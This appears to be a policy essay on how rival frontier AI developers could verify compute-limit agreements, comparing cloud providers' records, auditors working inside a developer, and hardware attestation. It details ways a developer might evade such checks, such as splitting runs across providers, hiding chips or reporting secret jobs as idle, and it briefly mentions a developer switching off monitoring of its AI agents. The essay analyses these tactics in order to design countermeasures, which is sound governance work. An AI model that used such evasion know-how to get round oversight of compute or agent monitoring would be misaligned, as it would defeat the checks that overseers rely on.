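# Cloud Providers That Build Frontier AI as Witnesses to Their Rivals' Training Runs

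## What it would mean for a cloud provider to vouch for a rival

Google, Microsoft and Amazon are hyperscalers, or very large cloud companies, that rent computing power to AI developers. All three also build frontier models (models at or near the limit of current capability) or hold stakes in companies that do, so some of their largest customers are also their competitors. If AI developers agreed among themselves to limit how much they train, each would want evidence that the others were complying, and the hyperscalers' records would contain much of it.

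Suppose developer A promises its competitors not to start a training run above an agreed size for the next six months. A owns few data centers and rents most of its chips from provider B, a hyperscaler that also trains and sells models that compete with A's. The competitors do not want to rely on A's word, and A does not want them in its offices, so they ask B to confirm in writing that A kept the promise. B has the invoices, the network measurements and physical access to the data centers where A rents its chips.

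Real companies are already in these positions. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, buys computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft and earns more than 40 percent of its revenue through their cloud marketplaces. In early November 2026, Anthropic had not disclosed how much it pays each company or filed the computing contracts with its application to sell shares to the public. Outsiders therefore could not tell how its computing was divided among the three, let alone what it ran with each.

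### Renting, training and counting

A rents chips, networking and storage from B and decides what to run on them, an arrangement called infrastructure as a service. B knows less about A's work than its ownership of the hardware might suggest. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what cloud companies could do for AI regulation, points out that providers typically cannot, by design, inspect a customer's code and data. They do know who the customer is and what it rented. They also collect telemetry, which consists of routine measurements such as power draw and network traffic and does not include the customer's data.

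A can use the chips for two broad purposes, training and inference. Training a model means adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behavior, using a large body of data over weeks or months. Inference means running the trained model, for example to answer customers, write code for A's engineers or produce text on which A will later train another model. The same chips can do either, and A can switch them from one to the other within a day. Since A's promise covers only training, B has to tell the two apart, a task known as workload classification, or find a method that doesn't depend on the distinction.

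Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A 2023 US executive order, which the next administration rescinded, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of that size would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips working for 90 days at 34 percent of their peak speed. Providers bill in chip-hours, one chip for one hour, and this run would use about 130 million of them. Converting chip-hours to FLOP (compute accounting) requires assumptions about the type of chip and how hard it worked, but rivals could still write a limit in one unit and roughly check it in the other. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two reasons why computing power suits this purpose: inspectors can measure it, and only a few companies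 have enough of it to matter.

### Who relies on whom

The arrangement has four parties. A is the customer, which made the promise and wants others to believe it. B is the cloud provider. C is the rival, which holds back its own training only as long as it believes what B tells it. The fourth party is an auditor or regulator, which might check B's statement or might examine A directly, leaving B with little to do.

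Earlier proposals mostly leave C out. In Heim and colleagues' scheme, the provider is an intermediary between an AI company and a government. It keeps records, checks them against what the customer declared, and refers suspicious cases to a regulator. A regulator can demand more documents, punish false answers, and keep what it learns confidential. C cannot compel anyone, and it competes with A, so any detail that makes B's statement more convincing to C may also reveal something about A's business.

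Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes two roles, a Prover that trains models and a Verifier that checks them. He assumes that the Prover would break the rule if it could still appear to comply. That assumption is right for A, but Shavit's Prover also controls the chips. When A rents chips from B, A knows what it ran, while B controls the machines. C must therefore allow that either may be misleading it, perhaps for different reasons.

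Heim and colleagues would apply their rules equally to companies that train in their own data centers, so that no company escapes them by describing its usage as internal. So if B signs the agreement too, it can be a witness for A but needs someone else to be a witness for its own training runs.

### Three kinds of attestation

Writers on this subject use "attestation" to mean three different things, and relying on each requires the reader to trust different people.

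A provider attestation is a cloud company's signed statement about what a customer did on its machines. For example, the company might state that the customer had access to 40,000 chips from January to June. Anyone relying on the statement depends on the company's records and honesty.

In an audit attestation, an independent accountant or auditor gives a formal opinion on a claim that a company makes about itself. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose such a regime in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. The developer would log every workload with the chip-hours it used, sort the workloads by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI development needs such reports. Because the developer makes the claim,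 its cloud provider need not write anything, though an auditor could ask to see the provider's invoices.

Hardware attestation works without a human signatory. Some recent processors, including the H100, have a protected area that the machine's operator cannot read, and the chip can produce a cryptographically signed report on the software running there. Running a workload in such an area is called confidential computing. Heim and colleagues describe how a customer could use these reports to show a provider or regulator one agreed fact about a workload without handing over the code or data. C would then rely more on the chip's manufacturer and the soundness of the cryptography than on B's written statements. In 2024 Heim and colleagues judged that nobody had yet fully validated these techniques in production. A report from one chip also doesn't show what other chips were doing. *A System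 Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper on checks between rival states, therefore considers equipment outside the chip that operators could fit quickly to existing data centers.

### What the provider would be signing

C could ask B for any of three sentences. They sound alike, and the knowledge they require differs a great deal.

The statement "This customer used Y chip-hours" requires the least from B, which already records chip-hours for billing. Heim and colleagues consider it highly difficult or impossible for a customer to alter this sort of record to avoid monitoring. Strictly, "used" here means "allocated", because B also bills for chips that A reserved but left idle. The figure doesn't show what the chips were doing.

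B can sometimes establish that "No run above X took place on our machines" from the invoice alone, because a customer's total usage is an upper bound on the size of any single job within it. Suppose X is 10²⁶ operations and A rented 5,000 H100s for 90 days. A then had about 11 million chip-hours, a twelfth of what a run of that size needs on the estimate above, so B can rule it out.

That bound is too loose to be of much use for a frontier developer. Suppose A rented 200,000 chips for the same 90 days. Its 432 million chip-hours would be enough for three forbidden runs, but A could also have done none and used the time to serve customers and test ideas on small models. Developers use most of their computing for things other than the final training run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that final training runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research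 and development computing in 2024. Its figures are 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers.

To sign the sentence for a customer of that size, B would have to classify A's workloads from telemetry or get A to account for its hours. Shavit's proposal relies partly on the second method, in which a developer helps show that it did not carry out a forbidden run by proving which other runs it did carry out. If documented smaller jobs account for all the compute B billed, none of it went to a large run. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) similarly suggests that providers may want to demonstrate which models customers trained on their chips, as evidence against unreported large runs.

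The words "on our machines" also matter, because A could train a model to 60 percent of the limit with B, copy the weights to a second provider and continue there for another 60 percent. Both providers could truthfully sign a statement that no run above X took place on their machines, even though A had exceeded the limit by a fifth. Heim and colleagues raise this kind of evasion and recommend that providers record how fast a customer can compute as well as the total, because access to frontier-rate computing is suspicious even when the total at any one provider stays low.

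B does not know enough to say "This customer kept the agreement." According to Lifland, a verifier must establish both that the computing power it can see went where the developer claims and that the developer has no other, hidden computing power. B may be able to help with the first, for its own machines, but it cannot see A's data centers or what A rents elsewhere. How much this matters depends on the developer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which estimates what each developer uses separately from what it owns, notes that some frontier developers mainly use capacity rented from other companies.

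Even a witness who saw every chip would need to know which computing the agreement counts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would count all the computing a project uses, and warns that without a standard method it remains unclear which activities to include. A might train a model with 0.9X and then use another 0.3X to refine it by reinforcement learning, a later stage of training based on trial and reward. A would have broken its promise if the rule counts the whole project but kept it if the rule counts only the initial stage, and B's records would be the same either way.

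Rivals might also agree on something other than the size of a run. Dean and Larsen would limit the share of computing used for capabilities research, though they concede that they cannot define such research precisely. The Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, calls the term "pacing" vague and says it could cover many measures. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists other possible promises, such as that the model running on certain chips has passed particular tests, or that training follows agreed code and data. According to Heim and colleagues, checking promises like these requires seeing the customer's code or data, at least until confidential computing matures.

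A careful provider would therefore attest to the chip-hours and, where its records allow, state that no large run took place, but it would decline to certify compliance. These limited statements could still be useful, because an auditor with A's own account of its usage could compare it with B's invoice, and A would have to explain any discrepancy.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) described cloud providers as a promising place for mechanisms that build trust, since one provider serves many customers. In 2026, developers began to ask for verification themselves. On June 4, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and that each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped.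 They conceded that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. On July 28, employees of several frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which lists 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

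Neither text commits anyone to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) observed of the July statement in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Some critics doubt that anyone ever will. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Anthropic and the July signatories also didn't specify who would do the confirming.

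Three kinds of witness have support. Heim and colleagues make the case for the cloud provider, which already holds usage records and typically serves several developers. Lifland, and Dean and Larsen, prefer an independent auditor with access to the developer's own logs. Anthropic has moved some way toward this approach. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, includes figures on how it allocates its computing and a plan to embed outside evaluators in the company. Shavit prefers evidence from the hardware. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on checks between rival states, also takes this approach. In its design, network taps capture what ran, and the verifier receives only signed hashes, short codes that commit the developer to its evidence without revealing it. *Verification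 for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that a scheme with purpose-built hardware could be feasible in a few years with serious effort. The three camps disagree about how much a provider can infer from bills and telemetry, and how much of a developer's training any one provider hosts. They also disagree about what the law lets B tell C, whether B would benefit more from covering for A or exposing it, and how much an auditor's opinion can certify. The underlying question is whose word C would accept before holding back its own training.

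## The case for cloud providers as witnesses

The case for relying on B comes mainly from two papers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that US cloud companies check who rents very large amounts of computing power and report high-risk customers to the government. A year later, Heim and colleagues proposed that the companies also check what those customers do and cut them off if they break the rules. Both papers address regulators, but much of their argument also applies to an agreement among competitors because it depends on how the cloud business works.

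### Four jobs for a provider

Heim and colleagues give providers four roles:

- A securer protects the customer's models and data, for example by keeping thieves away from the weights of a newly trained model.
- A record keeper stores information about who used its machines and how much. A regulator could ask for these records if it suspected that a developer had failed to report a large run.
- A verifier compares what the customer declares with what the records show. If a developer says it spent its chip-hours on several small models, the provider checks whether the pattern of use fits.
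- An enforcer withholds or withdraws the chips, for example by refusing to start a large job until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

Governments already use other private companies in this way. Airlines keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to people who break the rules.

C mainly needs B as a record keeper and verifier. It might also want B as an enforcer, able to stop a forbidden run as well as report it, but A would then be giving a competitor the power to halt its work. Heim and colleagues treat enforcement and verification as separate, so an agreement could adopt one without the other. They rated record keeping as highly feasible with the tools of 2024. They were a little less confident about verification, judging that providers could "likely" recognize large training runs from telemetry.

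### Why a few witnesses might be enough

A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips, and Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that those chips had to be in the same place to work together. Egan and Heim add that developers prefer one large, well-connected cluster to the same number of chips spread across several data centers. A witness therefore needs to watch only a few very large installations.

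Few companies can build and run such clusters. Egan and Heim name Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia as examples in the United States. They expect most customers to use far less computing than any sensible threshold and a handful to use far more. An order worth tens of millions of dollars usually goes through a sales team, so the provider learns of it before the work begins.

These companies already keep usage records because they bill by the hour. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that many also collect measurements from clusters and individual machines to improve their services. Their paper goes beyond Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal, which relied on chip-hours and left measurements such as network traffic to future work. The proposal also set inference aside, while the later paper covers both training and large-scale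 inference.

Invoices are also useful as evidence because A and B have opposing interests in the number of hours billed. B loses revenue if it records too few hours and faces a dispute from A if it records too many. To mislead C, the two companies would have to agree on a false figure and keep it separate from the one they use for payment. This safeguard is weaker when B owns part of A, and Heim and colleagues warn that closely linked companies have unusually strong "incentives to collude on false reporting".

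If all of this holds, a few companies could report on a large share of frontier training without reading anyone's code or data. C could get comparable figures for many of its competitors from those companies. A would not have to let outsiders into its offices, and nobody would have to wait for new chips.

The obvious way to evade such a scheme is to divide a run among providers. Heim and colleagues reply that each new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much training compute as the last. If the limit is just above what today's models used, a developer would need more than ten providers to train the next generation and stay under the limit at each. It would struggle to find that many with enough chips, let alone use them all unnoticed.

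That reply works against a large violation but not against a small one, such as a run that uses 60 percent of the limit at each of two providers. Small violations could also become more valuable, since Egan and Heim expect better algorithms to achieve the same results with less computing, and that change might require a lower threshold. The providers would have to compare their customers' records to catch a run split between them, and competition law may restrict that.

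The argument also assumes that developers rent their chips. Heim and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that some developers trained models in their own data centers, and every cluster a developer builds for itself reduces what outside providers can vouch for.

### The comparison with banks

Know-your-customer rules require banks to establish who their clients are. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act and later laws also require them to monitor accounts, report suspicious activity to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, and identify the people who ultimately own a corporate client.

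Egan and Heim would give cloud companies similar duties toward customers above a computing threshold. They suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4. The provider would verify the customer's registration, directors and owners, ask what the computing was for, and watch for usage that did not match the stated purpose. Because usage accumulates over time, the provider would set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and cut off any customer that reached it without completing the checks.

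Egan and Heim also describe the mixed record of these rules in banking. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements, and compliance was low. Reports rose sharply in 1985, after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Customers responded by splitting their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice known as structuring. Compliance cost US financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Egan and Heim expect a much lighter burden for cloud companies, because so few of their customers would cross the reporting threshold.

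The comparison with banks fits C's situation badly. Banks check identities because criminals hide behind shell companies, but C already knows who A is and wants to know what A did. A cloud provider is less able than a bank to answer that question. A bank can see how much money moved and which account received it, whereas a provider can see how many chips A used but, as Egan and Heim concede, may have difficulty verifying what A used them for.

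The years of weak enforcement are the most worrying precedent for a voluntary agreement. Banks had a legal duty to report and often failed to do so until a regulator imposed a serious penalty. B would have no such duty unless a government created one. B also competes with A, whereas banks seldom compete with the clients they report on.

### The rule the US government proposed

The US government came close to imposing part of this scheme. In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The aim was to stop foreign hackers from renting US servers anonymously. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on October 30, 2023, extended the idea to AI. It told the department to require a report whenever a foreign customer used a US provider to train a large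 model that could assist cyberattacks. The order also made developers report their own largest runs.

On January 29, 2024, the department published a draft covering both sets of duties, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). A provider would have had to report that a training run existed and give the customer's name, address, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. It would also have had to estimate the number of computational operations used in the run. The draft left the technical definition of a covered model to later notices.

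Providers that broke the rule could have faced civil or criminal penalties. The duty applied to runs that a provider knew about or should have known about. The draft defined knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that a run was taking place. A provider therefore could not have escaped the duty by deliberately ignoring the signs.

The reporting duty covered only foreign customers, so Amazon would generally have had nothing to report about a US developer such as Anthropic. The rule would therefore have produced little evidence about most of the developers in the July 2026 statement on pacing. To close this gap, Heim and colleagues recommended that providers also keep records on domestic frontier developers. The government could then have checked developers' claims about themselves against their providers' records.

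Industry groups opposed the draft. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called know-your-customer requirements costly, burdensome and ineffective at reducing abuse of cloud services at scale. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, expected the draft to harm a wide range of companies and internet users, as well as national security. Much of this criticism concerns the draft's breadth, since it would have required providers to verify every foreign customer, however small. That criticism applies less to a scheme limited to frontier training, which is all that Heim and colleagues defend.

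On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, ending the specific mandate for reports on AI training. The 2021 order appears to remain in force, since a White House notice from March 2026 lists it among the measures taken under a continuing national emergency over cyberattacks and does not mention a revocation. The department could therefore still try to require identity checks on foreign customers.

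The draft appears to be dormant. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the draft as proposed but not enacted, based on a text collected in March 2025. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a July 2026 summary of the department's agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, does not include it among the pending, completed or withdrawn rules. The summary covers only rules that affect trade, so the omission is weak evidence. The department has probably neither finalized nor formally withdrawn the draft, in which case it places no duty on providers today.

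### When the reader is a competitor

In both papers and the draft rule, the provider reports to a government. If the reports went to C instead, B would have to write something different.

Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could protect privacy by contacting the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. A government can treat silence as a sign of compliance, because it can inspect the provider and punish it for failing to report. C can't inspect or punish B, so it can't tell from silence whether A kept its promise, B failed to look, or B is protecting a valuable customer. C would therefore need regular signed statements from B, even when nothing had gone wrong. This is harder for B than giving an occasional warning, because B must have enough evidence to say that no forbidden run took place.

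The contents would change too. An investigator could use payment details and IP addresses to trace a hacker, but C doesn't need them. C needs to know how much computing A used or whether any run exceeded the limit. The estimate of operations would have been the most useful part of the draft's report for C, but it covered only a single run, not A's total use.

The draft's confidentiality provisions would also have kept the records from C. AGORA's copy of the text shows that providers would have needed methods to prevent sharing with third parties, except where the rule or other law allowed it, and would have had to keep the records from employees without a need to know. A would probably want the limit on employees in any agreement, since it would keep B's own model builders away from A's records. But A would have to accept an exception to the limit on third parties so that C, a competitor,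 could see at least the few figures it needs.

Mistakes would do more damage as well. A regulator that receives a false alarm can question A in private and close the case. C might take the same alarm as proof of cheating and restart its own training before A could answer.

Finally, someone has to check B itself. Heim and colleagues accept that providers would need supervision, and propose spot checks, a register of advanced chips, whistleblower protection and possibly licenses. A government can impose these measures by law, but competitors would have to write equivalents into their agreement and persuade B, which may not have signed it, to accept them.

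Heim and colleagues describe an arrangement for allied countries that might help here. A US provider would report on a foreign customer to the customer's own government, which would pass some of the information to the United States. Among rival developers, B could similarly send its records to a body that both A and C trust, which would give C only its conclusion. But if A is willing to let such a body examine it, C may prefer that the body start with A's own logs, which can show what each job was for.

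## The case for an independent auditor inside the developer

A cloud provider that builds frontier AI can count the chips a rival developer rents, but it usually can't see what they were used for. The developer's systems record who started each job, which code it ran and what data it used. An auditor working inside the developer could read those records and, unlike the cloud provider, would have no model of its own to sell.

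The most detailed plans for such audits all come from the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development and proposals for governing it. In August 2026, its *How to pace the US frontier* recommended auditors "acting like privileged internal employees" to check how US developers divide their computing. In November, Lifland argued that almost any slowdown should start with such checks, and a week later Dean and Larsen set out a procedure for them. Both November proposals call the developer's audited report a verified compute allocation disclosure.

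### From the log to the published figures

The procedure starts with a database in which A logs every workload and the chip-hours it used. Under Dean and Larsen's plan, each entry also gives the type of chip, the time window and the person or account responsible. For a research job, A adds the code and datasets, along with links to any AI agent that started the job or that the job started. For inference, A records which model ran, how much text it processed and whether any of that text later went into training. A also keeps the transcript, unless the customer's contract forbids it. In that case, the auditor can see how much computing the customer used but can't read what the customer did with it.

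A then adds up the chip-hours. Developers use several generations of chips from several manufacturers, so A must convert them to a common unit, such as the work an H100 does in an hour. The conversion can change the result considerably. Suppose A does research on 100,000 new chips and serves customers on 100,000 H100s. Research then accounts for half of the raw chip-hours. If each new chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, research's true share is 71 percent, but it appears to be 67 percent if A claims a ratio of only 2. Dean and Larsen propose that A publish its ratios so that C can check them against what it knows about the same chips.

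Next, A's staff and AI classifiers sort the workloads by whether they advance capabilities. Capabilities work includes training better models, experimenting with algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, and any inference that supports these. A project that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen concede that they can't define the category precisely, but they argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as A can't make its models much more capable through permitted work.

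In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested a way to avoid part of this problem. Its plan would require developers to spend a minimum share of their computing, for example 25 percent, on safety research and to publish nearly all the code and results. A developer could still use that share for capabilities research, but its competitors could then use the discoveries for free. The auditor would mainly have to check that the developer had published the work. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that too much openness could make the research less useful, since a developer might keep its best methods out of experiments it had to publish.

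A also estimates how much of its computing was idle, which includes spare machines, downtime and new equipment not yet in service. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an imaginary developer, before and after it moves computing away from capabilities research:

| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic later used in training | 2% | 1% |
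| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The computing that counts toward capabilities, which is the first two rows combined, falls from 66 to 20 percent. Dean and Larsen would go further and cap it at 15 percent. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would add a year before the period when AI systems rapidly accelerate their own development. They don't think a year would be enough to make that period safe, and would use the time to put a more lasting policy in place.

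About every two weeks, A would publish these shares with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to the computing they used. If a tenth of the computing in that category were really capabilities research, the chance that the 30 included at least one mislabeled project would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. If only 2 percent were mislabeled, the chance would be about 45 percent for one report and 91 percent over four. Those odds assume that A doesn't choose the sample and that a reader can recognize a mislabeled project from A's description.

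Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Lifland considers publication desirable but not essential. A and C could therefore have the auditor send its findings only to the parties to their agreement.

### Why the plans need an inventory and a record of use

According to Lifland, an auditor has to establish how much computing power A has and what A did with it, because there are two ways to cheat. A can mislabel work on chips the auditor knows about, or do the forbidden work on chips the auditor doesn't know about. Correctly classifying all the work on 200,000 chips proves little if A has another 60,000 elsewhere.

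He applies this argument to promises that don't mention computing. Suppose A agrees that its researchers will use only AI models at least nine months old, so that its newest systems can't speed up its own research. To check this, the auditor has to know that no chip inside A is running a newer model for researchers. It also has to know that A isn't getting the same help through its public service or from another company's model. If A promises to monitor its AI agents for dangerous behavior, the auditor has to confirm that A hasn't switched the monitoring off on any chip.

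Dean and Larsen argue more generally that a slowdown has to reduce something that goes into AI development, such as computing or labor, or impose a safeguard that makes development less efficient. A developer can evade either kind of rule by breaking it on some of its chips and hiding or misreporting what those chips did. The main exception is a plan under which everyone switches off their chips. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate a cap on research computing as about as good as a rule against using new models for research, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two.

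The argument is strong for the inventory, since almost any rule fails if a developer has enough hidden chips. It is weaker for the detailed record of use, because in this example A promises only to avoid a training run above a certain size. An auditor needs to show that no block of A's chip-hours was both large enough for such a run and unexplained, but doesn't have to decide whether thousands of smaller experiments were about safety or capabilities.

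Lifland anticipates this reply and argues that a promise to delay training runs is too weak. While A waits, its researchers can keep improving their algorithms, and once the limit expires A can apply all the improvements at once. Competitors or foreign governments could also steal the unused methods. He therefore wants to limit the research too, which requires the full classification. Readers who think delaying large runs is worthwhile in itself could settle for a simpler audit. Lifland says he has medium confidence in his arguments.

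The task may be technically feasible. The United Nations brief lists the amount and allocation of computing among the properties inspectors could verify now or soon.

### How much an audit might miss

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure could withstand a developer determined to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even against significant efforts to cheat. That figure is their own projection, not the result of a trial audit. They also say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

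How much an error of 6 percent matters depends on what A has promised. If the error is a share of A's total computing, A might report using 15 percent for capabilities research but actually use 21 percent, which would exceed a 15 percent cap by two-fifths.

For a limit on the size of training runs, the result depends on how many chips A has. With 200,000 H100s over 90 days, 6 percent is about 26 million chip-hours, a fifth of what a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs, which C could tolerate. With a million H100s, it is about 130 million chip-hours, enough for the whole run. The same quality of audit therefore becomes less useful to C as A adds chips, unless the auditor pays particular attention to large jobs.

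Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers limits on computing easy to measure and agree on but "fairly easy to game". Dean and Larsen share some of this worry, listing deception by executives and conspiracies among staff that leadership doesn't know about. They also expect developers to find ways to meet the target while defeating its purpose, which can happen without an outright lie. For example, an optimistic manager might sincerely classify a project as safety research even though it will also make the next model stronger.

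Dean and Larsen's remedy is to make the developer liable for mistakes. A could first include the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large AI developers. Later it could move the disclosure into its financial reports, where false statements carry more serious liability. Dean and Larsen expect that chief executives and boards would then check the figures carefully to protect themselves. This seems plausible for errors that start lower down in the company. Liability would do less to deter a chief executive who has decided to break the agreement and thinks the auditor won't notice.

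The auditor also needs A's continued cooperation. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August post objected that a developer could welcome auditors while their findings had no consequences for it, then restrict them once an audit might constrain its training. Another reader replied that bank examiners avoid this problem because the law gives them access. The AI Futures Project notes that Congress might have to act before a government agency could compel audits. Without such a law, A and C would have to agree in advance that C may treat any withdrawal of access as a violation.

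### Computing that never enters the log

The most serious objection to this approach is that A keeps the log. If A rents 60,000 chips from another provider for three months and leaves them out of the database, the auditor can check every entry and still miss a forbidden run. Dean and Larsen count computing outside the company among the attacks that worry them most. In describing the disclosure, they recommend that A state explicitly that it is not doing this. A false statement would expose A to liability, but the auditor would still be relying on A's word.

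A cloud provider's records offer an independent check on a developer's log of its chip use. The auditor would ask the provider for its invoices directly, so that the developer couldn't alter or withhold them, and compare the total with the log. Suppose the provider billed the developer for 432 million chip-hours, but the log accounts for only 380 million, including idle time. The developer would have to explain the missing 52 million, which is about 40 percent of what a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs.

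This requires much less of B than vouching for A's conduct would. B would confirm a number it already keeps for billing, and the auditor would interpret it, so C would never need to see the invoice.

The comparison works only for providers that the auditor knows about. The auditor could ask every large cloud company whether it rented chips to A or its affiliates, and could search A's payments for others. Even at $2 per chip-hour, 130 million hours would cost $260 million, which A would have to pay from some account. But an investor or partner could rent the chips on A's behalf, and the rental would then appear in neither A's invoices nor its payments. Chips that A owns don't appear on cloud invoices either, so the auditor would need purchase records and visits to A's data centers.

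A could also report the correct total but mislabel how it used the chips. Because B's invoice covers idle chips too, A could run a secret job on 7 percent of its chips and report them as idle, and its log would still match the invoice. For a developer with 200,000 chips, that is about 30 million chip-hours over 90 days. To catch this, the auditor would need measurements of what the chips were doing as well as the bill.

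Cloud providers may also be able to help detect developers that split or modify their workloads to avoid regulation. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist derive a possible detection method from realistic assumptions about what providers can do. Their work supports searching a provider's records for suspicious patterns as well as checking total compute.

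The November proposals don't appear to include the comparison with invoices. Cloud providers have no role in Dean and Larsen's instructions for logging, classification and disclosure. The AI Futures Project's August list of possible auditors includes independent firms, a government agency, representatives of other companies, the public and whistleblowers, but not the companies that rent out the chips. But the comparison would fit easily into the plan, because Lifland already requires a check for hidden computing and B's records cover part of it.

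Some outside help would not appear on the invoices. A could pay another AI company to generate training data with that company's models, and the company's provider would bill the company instead of A. The AI Futures Project proposes that developers promise not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data. An auditor could check purchases and datasets for violations, but it would again depend partly on what A chose to record.

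*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verification between hostile states, argues that totals, such as the share of computing used for training, give too little information to rule out secret AI development. It calls for evidence from each workload, captured in a form that nobody can later replace. Dean and Larsen's auditor would also look at individual workloads, but through a database that A's own staff and software fill in.

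## The case for proof from the hardware

An auditor who uses A's log or B's statement has to trust the company that supplied it to be honest. Supporters of hardware evidence propose that the machines doing the training also produce signed records of it, which C could check without relying on either company.

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, argues for proof from the hardware by analogy with a network cable, which can carry only so much data per second, whatever its owner intends. Ideally, a developer could show in the same way that its chips were incapable of forbidden training. Such chips would be too inflexible for the AI industry, so Gloria Z instead proposes making it impossible to run forbidden software undetected.

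There are two ways to attempt such a proof. Confidential computing is already on sale and relies on secret keys inside the chips. Zero-knowledge proofs of training rely mainly on mathematics, but nobody has yet built a system that works for a frontier model.

### From start-up to signed report

Chipmakers developed confidential computing for customers who don't want the owner of a rented machine to see their data. The details vary by manufacturer, but the process has five main steps:

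1. The processor sets up a protected area, known as a trusted execution environment (TEE). In current cloud products this is usually a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that can share physical hardware with others. The processor encrypts the area's memory, so B's staff and software see only scrambled data.
2. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware calculates a hash of each piece of software that loads. Changing a single character of a program changes its hash. The hardware combines the hashes into a record called a measurement, which software can add to but can't rewrite.
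3. The chip draws on a unique secret key that the manufacturer fused into it at the factory. This key certifies a second key, which signs reports.
4. C's auditor sends the machine a random number and receives a signed report containing that number, the measurement and the version of the chip's internal software. The random number prevents A from sending an old report.
5. The auditor's computer checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the chip's internal software has no known flaws, and that the measurement matches a program the auditor has approved.

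AI work also needs accelerators such as GPUs, which have their own processors and memory. Nvidia's H100 GPU has its own key and produces a report. The main processor can add that report to its own and encrypt the data passing between itself and the GPU. For accelerators without built-in support for this, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a second approach, which extends the main processor's protected area to include them.

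A matching measurement shows that A loaded the approved program, but not that the program is any good. Someone has to read the source code and confirm that it produces software with that hash. The measurement also has to include every setting that affects the program's behavior. Otherwise A could load an approved monitoring program and switch off its logging through a setting that the hardware didn't measure. Gloria Z reports that when the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI system, it found that incomplete measurement was a major source of weaknesses.

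### What a rival could learn from a report

To check A's promise, C would want to know how many operations a program performed, as well as its name. A could run its training code under an approved monitor that counts operations and regularly signs the total. C would then get a total for each workload without seeing A's code or data.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call such records workload certificates and say that developers have already released a limited open-source version. The technology is still young, and RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* advised readers in August 2025 not to use AICert, an early tool of this kind, in production. Simpler uses of confidential computing are further along, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it to run safety tests on a model in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit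 OpenMined.

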